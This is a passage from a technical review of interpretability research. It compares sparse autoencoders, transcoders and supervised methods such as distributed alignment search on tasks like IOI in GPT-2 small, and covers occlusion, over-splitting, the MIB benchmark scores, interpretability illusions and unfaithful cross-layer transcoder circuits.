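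A third reason is that a feature's activity and its effect depend on different weights. An SAE uses one set of directions to compute when a feature is active and another to add the feature to the reconstruction. *Steering LLMs?*, a 2026 paper on using SAE features to control models, treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. A feature can be good at detecting a pattern without being good for controlling the model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, similarly distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the model's output. They argue that people who had tried to control models with SAEs chose features by the text that activated them, and so often chose the wrong ones.

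For IOI, the researchers tested the feature labels directly by using F1 scores to choose which features to edit. They removed the active features that best matched the old value and added those that best matched the new one. With the 2024 task SAEs, this worked only slightly worse than letting the algorithm choose freely, so the labels on those SAEs were a fairly good guide to which features to change. With the full-distribution SAEs, editing this way again took many changes.

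### How larger features hide smaller ones

The supervised dictionary also helped expose information that an SAE had failed to separate. The queries of name mover 10.0 contain both the S name and the IO name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But the task SAEs learned features for most IO names and for hardly any S names. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion.

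They first checked whether bad training settings were the cause. They used 100,000 prompts, more than there are combinations of names and order, and dictionaries of up to 8,192 features. They varied the sparsity penalty by a factor of 100 and trained for up to 6,000 passes through the data. In the best runs, about 85% of the IO names had a feature with an F1 score of at least 0.5. For the S names, the figure never exceeded about 10%, or 22 of the 216 names.

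The supervised features suggested an explanation. In these queries, the vectors for IO names are slightly longer than the vectors for S names. To test whether this mattered, the researchers shrank the IO features in the activations,

$$a_\alpha(p)=a(p)-\alpha\,u_{\text{IO}}$$

where $u_{\text{IO}}$ is the supervised feature for the prompt's IO name, and trained new SAEs on the result. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs found fewer IO names and more S names. The information about the S name had been in the activations all along, and weakening the IO features was enough to bring it out.

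They then built a toy model in which each artificial activation was the sum of two random vectors, one from a "long" set and one from a "short" set. The sets differed only in length, and their average lengths matched those in head 10.0. At a strict F1 threshold of 0.9, SAEs easily found a feature for every long vector but had more trouble with the short ones. The gap shrank at lower thresholds and eventually disappeared, so the SAEs had often learned something about the short vectors, but less cleanly.

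The SAE's training loss gives some reason to expect this. Leaving out a vector of length $r$ adds $r^2$ to the squared error, while representing it at full strength adds $\lambda r$ to the sparsity penalty, where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Representing it therefore saves roughly

$$r^2-\lambda r$$

With $\lambda=1$, this comes to 6 for a vector of length 3 and 3.75 for one of length 2.5. Representing the longer vector gives a larger benefit, but the shorter one is still worth representing, so this simple calculation doesn't explain why nearly all the S names were missing.

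Occlusion could easily mislead a researcher studying the circuit with only these SAEs. They would find the IO name in these queries, where the reference circuit doesn't predict it, and might miss the S name, which the circuit does predict.

### How one property becomes many features

The order of the names has only two values, so two features should be enough to represent it. But in the same queries of head 10.0, the task SAEs used ten or more. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts with the same name order, and the sets mostly didn't overlap. The researchers found no clear meaning in the sets, and they call this pattern over-splitting.

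Over-splitting lowers F1 scores much more than it hurts editing. If ten features divide the "IO first" prompts equally, each has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, for an F1 of about 0.18, so none would count as a feature for the order. But on any single prompt, perhaps only one of the ten is active, and the editing algorithm can swap it for whichever feature is active on the target prompt. This may be why the 2024 task SAEs could edit the order with few changes. Features without a readable meaning work well for control here, which is the reverse of the problem with the full-distribution SAEs.

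Makelov and colleagues tested whether the SAE was overfitting by memorizing accidental groups of prompts. They compared SAEs trained from different random starting points and on different data sets. The features for order were more similar across runs than chance would predict, which suggests that overfitting isn't the whole cause.

Their toy model shows that the training loss itself can favour splitting. Each artificial activation has 100 dimensions and comes from one of two clouds of points:

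$$x=\pm\mu+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I_{100}),\qquad \lVert\mu\rVert_2=2$$

The sign is positive or negative with equal probability and represents the two-valued property. One can tell the two clouds apart more than 95% of the time. A simple solution would have one feature pointing towards the centre of each cloud, and an SAE with only two features learns approximately this solution when the sparsity penalty is between 1 and 3.

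The researchers compared the lowest possible loss of such a two-feature SAE with the loss of an untrained SAE with 1,000 features. They drew the untrained SAE's directions at random from a scaled copy of the same two clouds and adjusted only the scale. This random SAE had the lower total loss for every penalty they tried. Its features don't depend on a training sample, so overfitting can't explain the advantage and more data wouldn't remove it. When they trained SAEs with many features on this data, the SAEs also learned solutions with many active features.

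A likely reason is that the centres account for only 4 of the average squared length of a point, which is 100 + 4 = 104. Two features that mark the centres leave nearly all of the remaining variation unexplained. With 1,000 directions available, some will happen to lie roughly in the direction of any given point, and activating them reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The loss combines the error on the whole activation with the penalty, and representing the coin flip cleanly does little to lower it. Makelov and colleagues don't think splitting is necessarily a failure of the SAE, since a two-valued property may not belong to the best sparse description of the activations. The narrow features for single start years in Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder may have a similar origin.

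### Better results from later SAEs

After the first version of the paper appeared, Makelov repeated the editing test more systematically for a 2024 workshop. This time, the best SAEs came close to the supervised features with only two changes per edit. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* calls the original comparison unfair to SAEs and describes what changed.

Makelov improved the training by replacing inactive features twice, gradually raising the learning rate after each replacement and gradually lowering it at the end. For each location, he chose the sparsity penalty and training checkpoint whose edited activations came closest to the true targets, whereas the original study had selected SAEs by their sparsity and the logit difference they recovered. He also tried two newer designs. A gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. A top-k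 SAE has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features.

| SAE trained on IOI prompts | Edits with two changes, compared with supervised edits |
|---|---|
| Standard, with better training | markedly less accurate |
| Gated | close in accuracy, but removes more weight |
| Top-k, with three active features | close in accuracy, and better than gated in most cases |

Nobody tested how much each of these changes contributed. The design matters, since standard SAEs with the same improved training and selection still did worse. This may be because the usual penalty on total strength makes every feature too weak. If features are 20% too weak, removing one leaves 20% of the old name behind, and adding another supplies only 80% of the new name. Gated and top-k SAEs largely avoid this problem.

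The researchers trained the SAEs without labels but used their knowledge of the task at several other points. They chose training prompts in which little varies except the names, the order, the place and the object. They used true target activations to help select SAEs, and the editing algorithm used those activations again on every prompt. For the top-k SAEs, Makelov used only the final checkpoint and fixed the number of active features in advance, which reduces the concern about selection. But he set that number to three because the supervised dictionary has three. The results show that an SAE can learn good features for editing these properties under favourable conditions, but someone who didn't already know the circuit might not have obtained the same SAE.

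*SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* also examined which training statistics predict good edits, using 56 SAEs for each location. Having few active features predicted good edits better than recovering the logit difference did. This is partly because the test favors SAEs with few active features when the number of changes is small. Removing one of three active features changes a large part of an activation, while removing one of 25 usually changes very little.

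Choosing features by their F1 scores still made the edits noticeably less accurate. So even the better SAEs had a gap between the features that people can label and the features that work best for editing. The occlusion and over-splitting experiments used SAEs with a penalty on total strength, so they don't show whether top-k SAEs have the same two problems.

### Two further tasks

One of the 2024 study's main limitations was that it covered only one task and one model. The ICLR version adds two small studies. In the first, Makelov and colleagues edited the start year in the greater-than task, using standard task SAEs on the outputs of seven attention heads in GPT-2 small. Exchanging as few as two features gave the same prediction as patching in the true activations 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no edit. The start years ran only from 1701 to 1720, so this covers a small part of the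 original task. The 38% baseline is hard to interpret because the paper describes the test as a binary classification without naming the two classes.

The second study used a four-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The prompts describe a child who loves an animal and a sport and end with "really loved both", so the model can continue with either. Patching in the true activation for a different animal made the new animal the highest-ranked of the six animals in 77.1% of cases. A supervised edit did so in 73% of cases, while accuracy on the sport stayed at 82.8%.

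This study used top-k SAEs with 32 or 64 active features, trained on the model's own general training text. They reconstructed the activations well, but changing up to eight features did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised edit. Eight is a small share of 32 or 64 active features, so the limit was much stricter than in the IOI test, where the top-k SAEs had only three active features. Still, this is the paper's only result for a newer design trained on general text, and it resembles the earlier failures more than the later successes. Makelov and colleagues report no such SAEs for GPT-2 small, so it is unclear whether the newer designs would make SAEs trained on general text any better at editing IOI.

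## Benchmarks across more models and tasks

The editing tests on IOI in GPT-2 small depended on a circuit that people had already mapped by hand, and on a separate SAE for each query, key, value and output in it. Few other models have either. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to run similar tests without a hand-mapped circuit or those SAEs. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE features with several other methods on larger models. In both, methods that use labels to choose their directions mostly outperform SAEs.

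### Finding the sites without a circuit map

To find where a model represents a property such as the IO name, Venhoff and colleagues generate 250 pairs of prompts that differ only in that property. For each connection from one attention head to another, they want to know how much the logit difference $L$ would change if the connection carried its value from the other prompt. Patching every connection in turn would be slow, so they estimate the change from gradients:

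$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})\cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\Big|_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\Big|_{\text{corr}}\right)$$

Here $e$ is what the connection carries, and "clean" and "corr" are the two prompts of a pair. If $e$ were a single number that rose from 1 to 3, and the two gradients were 0.4 and 0.2, the estimate would be the change times the average gradient, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. One forward and one backward pass on each prompt give the estimates for all connections.

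They average the estimates over the pairs and keep the top 300 connections in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, or the top 1,600 in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They split these connections into a group that raises the logit difference and a group that lowers it. Because the estimates are rough, they then mean-ablate larger and larger parts of each group and keep the part with the biggest effect. They drop any group whose effect is less than 60% of the average.

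They fit a supervised dictionary by least squares at the remaining sites. Unlike Makelov and colleagues, they let the strength of each supervised feature vary from prompt to prompt, since many properties aren't just on or off. The procedure replaces the circuit map but still needs labels, because someone has to name the properties and write prompts that differ in only one of them.

The SAEs need an adaptation too. Most public SAEs describe the residual stream, while the sites in SAGE are the outputs of single heads. Venhoff and colleagues run the SAE on the stream and take the features that are active there. They keep those whose dot product with the head's output $h$ is at least average, and then solve for new strengths:

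$$c = (F^{T}F)^{-1}F^{T}h$$

The columns of $F$ are the directions of the remaining features. These strengths replace the SAE's own, which favors the SAE because it only has to supply suitable directions. But the adaptation can also put an SAE at a disadvantage, because training it to rebuild the whole stream does little to make it represent one head's small contribution separately. A poor score may therefore partly reflect the adaptation.

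### Results on IOI and induction

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for both sufficiency and necessity, and its edits succeeded more than 90% of the time in every group of sites. Two public SAEs, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, reconstructed the activations less well. Exchanging up to 16 of their features to edit the S name or the order barely changed the model's predictions. The larger SAE did somewhat better on the IO name in one group of sites. Full-distribution SAEs had failed in earlier tests, and the same happened here with different SAEs and with sites chosen by an algorithm.

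The test was easy for the supervised dictionary. It used ten names and three sentence templates, two for building the dictionary and one for testing it. The test template differs from one of the others only in the place and the object (a cafe and a cake instead of a store and an apple). Oddly, editing the S name in one group of sites often made the model predict a general word such as "the". Makelov and colleagues had edited the S name mainly in the heads that inhibit it, whereas SAGE automatically picks whichever connections have the largest effect, which does not necessarily recover the roles in the circuit.

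The second task was induction. The prompts repeat a random sequence of tokens along with a pattern of two names, and the model has to continue the pattern. Venhoff and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 on reconstruction and above 80% on edits in all three models, and they consistently beat the SAEs. In Gemma, the gap was smaller than on IOI. For one group of sites, exchanging two features produced the right edit in 25% of cases with an SAE of about 65,000 features and about 5% with one of 16,000. With 16 exchanges, the success rate was 40% to 50%, compared with 0% without an edit. Larger SAEs did better in most of these tests but never matched the supervised dictionaries.

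### Distributed alignment search

MIB has a track for locating causal variables, the intermediate quantities in a proposed account of how a model does a task. Its strongest baseline is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. DAS looks for a subspace of an activation that carries one such variable. It takes a base prompt and a counterfactual prompt, with activations $h_b$ and $h_c$, and swaps only the part of the activation inside the subspace:

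$$h' = h_b + VV^{T}(h_c - h_b)$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors. With the model's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts $V$ until the swap changes the model's output as the proposed account predicts. For name order in IOI, a single direction may be enough, since the variable has two values.

One MIB task uses multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four colours labeled A to D. The proposed account has two variables, the position of the right answer and the letter the model outputs. Suppose the right answer is D in the base prompt and Q, the second of four options labeled P to S, in the counterfactual prompt. Swapping in the counterfactual position should make the model answer "B", and swapping in the counterfactual letter should make it answer "Q". The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of prompts on which the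 model gives the predicted answer.

The benchmark compares DAS with desiderata-based masking, which learns which coordinates to swap but can't change the coordinates themselves. Researchers can apply the mask to the activation's own dimensions, to principal components, or to SAE features. MIB uses the term "neurons" for the dimensions of any hidden vector, not just the MLP units discussed in earlier sections. The mask also learns from labeled pairs, so the SAE gets help from labels here as well, though they are used to select among its features rather than to shape the directions, as in DAS.

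### Scores by model and task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the baseline scores alongside those of new entries from a public competition. The table shows the baseline scores in percent. Each cell gives the average over layers and sets of counterfactual prompts, with the best layer's score in parentheses. The city tasks come from RAVEL, a test of whether a method can change one attribute of a city without changing the others. "Carry" is the carried 1 in two-digit addition.

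| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | Gemma 2 2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
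| City's language | Gemma 2 2B | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Carry | Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Answer's position | Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
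| | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| Answer's letter | Gemma 2 2B | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |

MIB's best-known finding is that DAS did best and that SAE features were no better than neurons. The averages support this, with DAS highest in 13 of the 14 rows and neurons ahead of SAE features in all 12 rows that have both. The pattern is a little weaker when only the best layer is counted. SAE features then lead neurons by one point in three rows, while neurons lead by as much as 19 points in other rows. DAS has the best score outright in nine rows, ties for best in two, and loses in three.

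An average over layers favours a method that can find the variable in many layers, while the best layer's score shows whether the method can find it at all. For the answer's letter in Qwen, DAS leads neurons by 86 to 46 on average but only by 95 to 94 at the best layer. Success at many layers is useful only if the variable is really present in each of them, and critics of fitted subspaces have questioned whether it is.

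SAE features do better against principal components, with a higher average in 10 of 12 rows. The results at the best layer again differ, especially for the position of the answer in Gemma, where principal components reach 81 and SAE features 65. Swapping the whole vector reaches 77 there, so masking the SAE's features does worse than making no selection.

The track also includes IOI, with 10,000 training prompts and a private test set containing unseen names, but nobody entered that task in the competition.

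### Entries from 2025 and 2026

One team entered the causal-variable track of the 2025 competition with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a nonlinear function, and the other also adds a small neural network during training. On the city tasks in Llama, the simpler extension raised the average score from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country, and from 63 to 72 for language. The more complex one did about equally well. On the carry in Llama, the simpler extension scored 53, one point below ordinary DAS.

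Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model itself doesn't use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives an example from small networks that solve a task about whether items are equal. Linear maps found the proposed variables in some layers and did worse in others, which seemed to show where the network computes them. Nonlinear maps did equally well in every layer, so even their high scores couldn't be used to locate the variables.

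Newer methods that learn their directions without labels have done better than SAEs. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activation space as a set of regions, each with its own local directions, and selects among these with the same mask that MIB uses for SAE features. Its method beat SAEs and principal components by 3 to 16 points on the city tasks, and it beat masked neurons in five of six cases. On multiple choice, it beat SAEs by up to 15 points. Part of the SAEs' poor results on MIB may therefore come from the kind of dictionary they learn, not from learning without labels.

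DAS still performs best where the proposed variable is known, but it takes a lot of compute. *PLOT* (2026) first narrows down the variable's location with a matching method that needs less compute, then runs DAS there. On multiple choice in Gemma 2 2B, this scored 0.875 in about 25 minutes. Full DAS was the most accurate method but took roughly 20 times as long. Masked principal components scored 0.857 and masked SAE features 0.756, in line with the best-layer scores from the competition.

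*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) extends the comparison to IOI in GPT-2 small. It gives its own method the same number of dimensions as DAS at each site and adds a random subspace of that size as a baseline. These controls are useful because a larger subspace is more likely to succeed by chance. Across three runs of one multiple-choice experiment, scores varied by about ±0.9 points, so the one-point leads in the table above mean very little.

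### Success through an inactive pathway

A subspace that changes the model's answer as predicted need not be one that the model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates this with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = x\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and only unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 follows the input but has no effect on the output, while unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. With a base input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 5, patching along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve unit 3, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the predicted answer. The patch produces it by using the variation in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, a pathway that is inactive on every ordinary input.

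In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the directions in the neurons' space have no effect on the layer's output. DAS can combine one of these with a normally inactive direction that does affect the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda tested this on the name order in IOI. They used DAS to find one direction in MLP layer 8 and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at END. These sites lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but this MLP layer has no role in the reference circuit. The table shows the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. Values above 100% mean that the model preferred the wrong name on average. The table also shows how often each patch changed the prediction to that name.

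| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

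The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the entire layer slightly helps the model do the task. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other.

Overfitting is an unlikely explanation because the tests used new names, objects, places and templates. A stronger control replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices. DAS then found a direction with an even larger effect, which can't reflect anything the layer had learned.

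Inactive pathways are less of a concern for MIB scores from the residual stream than for those from attention outputs, the other place where the benchmark applies its methods. Everything that earlier layers have written at a token passes through the residual stream, so no earlier component can send the signal around a patch at that token. Flexible nonlinear maps are still a concern, because they can create a match in other ways.

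### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, accept that such directions exist but object to calling them illusions. In their view, the directions reflect how a network represents information, and a meaningful direction need not avoid the parts of the space that later layers ignore.

They argue that the test for an illusion also rejects the good direction in the toy network. The direction for unit 3 has a component that doesn't affect the output, because an increase in unit 3 can cancel a decrease in unit 2. Removing that component turns the direction (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the patch makes only 20% of the intended change.

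This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Patching normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the direction to that length makes the output 5 again. (A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would increase the loss, but by the arithmetic it would decrease it.) But the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because a network with one output has only one direction that matters. Since the test doesn't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, the toy example supports neither side's argument. The original paper had noted that rotating the hidden units would make the two directions swap roles.

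Wu and colleagues also dispute the IOI evidence. They regard a 4% success rate as a failure to find any structure, and they consider the share of logit difference removed a misleading measure. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. This is true when the difference is small to begin with, but GPT-2 small starts from about 3.5. Removing 46.7% of that lowers the odds of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1, which is a large effect for one layer.

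Accuracy alone is a poor guide here, as Wu and colleagues' own experiments show. DAS reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP layer, close to the original figures. The order information entered mainly through attention in layer 8, and leaving out heads 8.6 and 8.10 lowered accuracy most, which fits the reference circuit. But a direction in any single head scored 0%, and those two heads together scored less than 20%. Ranked by accuracy, the misleading direction in MLP 8 would come above S-inhibition head 8.6. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across many heads. The heads' low scores may also be partly because accuracy doesn't count interventions that move the answer only halfway.

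Wu and colleagues' criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. In it, Makelov, Lange and Nanda fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, for example to make a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction fitted to one pair may only return the other prompt's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones, as the IOI experiment did.

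### What labels buy and what they cost

Labels allow a method to target information that SAE training does little to separate, such as the S names in the queries of name mover 10.0. DAS can also adjust its directions based on how they affect the output. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, so it may not learn a separate feature for a direction that makes up little of the activation but strongly affects the answer.

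A supervised method such as DAS can test only a variable that someone has proposed. Every method scores below 45% on the carry in Gemma. The carry may be hard to find, or the model may add numbers without representing one. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, and DAS can't identify other variables to test.

A high score also leaves some doubt about which variable a direction tracks. In IOI, both groups trained DAS to find whether the repeated name comes first or second, but their directions may instead track which side of "and" the name is on. The supervised dictionary's order feature has the same ambiguity. A researcher could now use DAS to separate the two variables, but the idea for the labels would come from Kissane and colleagues' SAE features.

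## Models whose circuit was built by hand

In every comparison so far, researchers had to infer the reference circuit from experiments. When a dictionary disagrees with such a circuit, either one may be wrong, as with the two docstring heads that probably never belonged in theirs. Some researchers remove this doubt by setting a network's weights themselves. They know every step the network takes because they put it there, so they can check whether a dictionary finds it. (The toy models of occlusion and over-splitting that Makelov and colleagues used had known features but no steps between them.)

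### A two-step circuit and a one-step explanation

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong, Lange and colleagues built a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

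$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The sum $e+f$ is 1 if a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise, and $g+h$ does the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only if both XORs are true:

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

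Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoders also preserved the model's two-step computation, with second-layer features that read e, f, g and h. But under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT stopped using second-layer features. Eight of its 32 first-layer features produced all of its output, acting as a lookup table. Four each represent one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding values.

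Take the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, for which the answer is true.

| | Real network | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the first layer | neurons e and h, each at 1 | one feature, for this exact input |
| Written to the first layer's output | e = 1, h = 1 | e = 1, h = 1 |
| Active in the second layer | neuron i, at 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | nothing |
| Source of i = 1 | e and h | the first-layer feature, directly |

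A feature that recognizes this input could be as simple as ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3). It equals 4 − 3 = 1 here and is zero for the other 15 inputs. (The trained features are less tidy, and partly rely on cancelling one another.)

The two accounts predict different results if we set e to zero between the layers. In the real network, i becomes ReLU(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, so the answer changes. The CLT's feature reads the inputs before e is set to zero, so it still writes i = 1. Someone who trusted the CLT's circuit would conclude that e doesn't matter to the answer.

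### Why the shortcut costs little

A CLT feature pays a sparsity penalty for being active, but it can write to all later layers. The usual penalty depends on the length of everything the feature writes, joined into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length $r$ to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{r^2+\dots+r^2}=\sqrt{N}\,r$$

Writing to four layers therefore counts as 2$r$, while four separate features of the same strength would count as 4$r$. The tanh penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use adds even less for the extra length, because it levels off. In a CLT that keeps a fixed number of features, there is no penalty for writing to more layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, writing to more layers even helps a feature get selected, because the method ranks features by their activation multiplied by this joined length.

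The shortcut can use a large lookup table because the penalty doesn't limit the size of the dictionary. It may need one, since a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function.

The toy network is a less clear example of this than it seems. If a CLT's features copied the network's five neurons, three would be active on each of the four true inputs, one on each of the eight inputs with a single true XOR, and none on the other four, for an average of 1.25. The CLT that Lange and colleagues analyzed in detail has about two active features on average. The comparison is rough because they standardized the outputs, which makes a false answer a negative number that a feature or a constant term has to produce. Still, while the experiment shows that training can lead to the shortcut, it doesn't show that the shortcut is the sparsest possible solution.

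The most direct remedy they suggest is to penalize the length written to each layer separately and add up the penalties, so that writing to four layers would incur a penalty of 4$r$. They hadn't tried this, but a reader in the forum discussion reported trying it on Qwen 3 models and seeing little change in how active features were spread across layers. That is some evidence against the joined length as the main cause of skipped steps, though the spread of features is only an indirect sign of them. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training but would still allow shortcuts within that range.

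### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

Another reader argued that a single layer could compute this function, so a one-layer CLT might count as faithful. Lange replied that such a CLT couldn't count as faithful, because the real circuit has two steps and a CLT is meant to show how the model solved the task, not just to reproduce its outputs.

A third reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the network give very different answers, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. For this reader, unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs. Lange agreed that such a test would be interesting, perhaps in real language models too, but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two programs can multiply differently, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and still both give the correct answer on every input.

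The toy network illustrates Lange's point. An idealized lookup table could have four features like the one above, one for each true input. Its value for i would match the real network's on all 16 inputs and, by the arithmetic, on every other input whose values lie between −1 and 1. The two differ only outside that range. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and c = d = 1, for example, the network gives 0.5 and the table gives 0. A researcher who tried fractions between −1 and 1 would find no difference in the final answer, but setting e to zero would reveal one. So even someone who cares only about correct predictions has a reason to care about the steps, if those predictions include what happens when we change the model's internal activations.

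### Layer profiles in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

If CLTs also skip steps in language models, their early layers should do a disproportionate share of the computation. Lange and colleagues looked for this in two ways.

They first trained CLTs on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens of web text and about 10,000 features per layer. Layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had very few. To check whether GPT-2's activations caused this imbalance, they trained per-layer transcoders in the same way, with the loss summed over all layers. These had similar numbers of active features in each layer, so the imbalance comes from letting features write across layers.

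They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on 60 prompts (a figure caption mentions 45), which included memorized texts, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. Using only positive edges, they calculated the share of the contribution that comes from features in layers 0 to $n$:

$$C(n)=\frac{\sum_{\ell\le n}\sum_{k\in E_\ell}w_k}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{k\in E_\ell}w_k}$$

$E_\ell$ is the set of edges from features in layer $\ell$, and $w_k$ is the weight of edge $k$. With per-layer transcoders, this share rose roughly linearly. With the CLT, nearly all the contribution came from layers 0 and 1. This comparison is less controlled than the first because different teams trained the two dictionaries.

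Neither profile shows that a CLT has skipped anything. CLTs are meant to record a feature once, at an early layer, when several layers only reinforce it, and this also shifts features to earlier layers. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that persists through ten layers can look the same as a shortcut past nine of them. To tell the two apart, they recommend blocking what one layer passes to the next in the original model. The behaviour should survive if later layers only reinforce the feature and break if they transform it into something new. They didn't run this test on either language model.

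The concentration in the first layer also isn't universal. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a CLT for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B could divide its 360 active features per token among the layers in any proportion. It used 13.8 in layer 3, more than the difficulty of reconstructing that layer would suggest, but it used the most in layer 16 (14.4) and only 0.9 in the last layer. A CLT with the usual JumpReLU design peaked in the same middle layer. Early features apparently account for some of the later layers' output in this model too, but far from all of it. The features that Goodfire described for greater-than, probably in layers 7 to 9 of GPT-2 small, were also far from layer 0.

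The most specific evidence is a case study of the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders had features in late layers for forms of "sell" and for lists of present-tense verbs. On newly generated text, the verb features were active in 11 of 20 prompts that contained such lists and in none of 20 controls. Setting the verb features to negative values made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph had no counterpart to the verb features, and mostly linked its "sell" feature directly to features in the first two layers.

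In the per-layer transcoder graph, the model seems to use general grammar plus a correction for the memorized text, while in the CLT graph it seems to rely on memory alone. A reader objected that the CLT might simply have missed one feature here, and Lange replied that the penalty encourages it to miss such features. The steering results show that the verb features can influence the model on different kinds of text, which makes their absence from the CLT more likely to be an error. But Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right about this prompt and that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

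### A memorized point in a single layer

Per-layer transcoders can indeed invent things. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note, describes a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number:

$$y_j=\text{ReLU}(x_j)+\text{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

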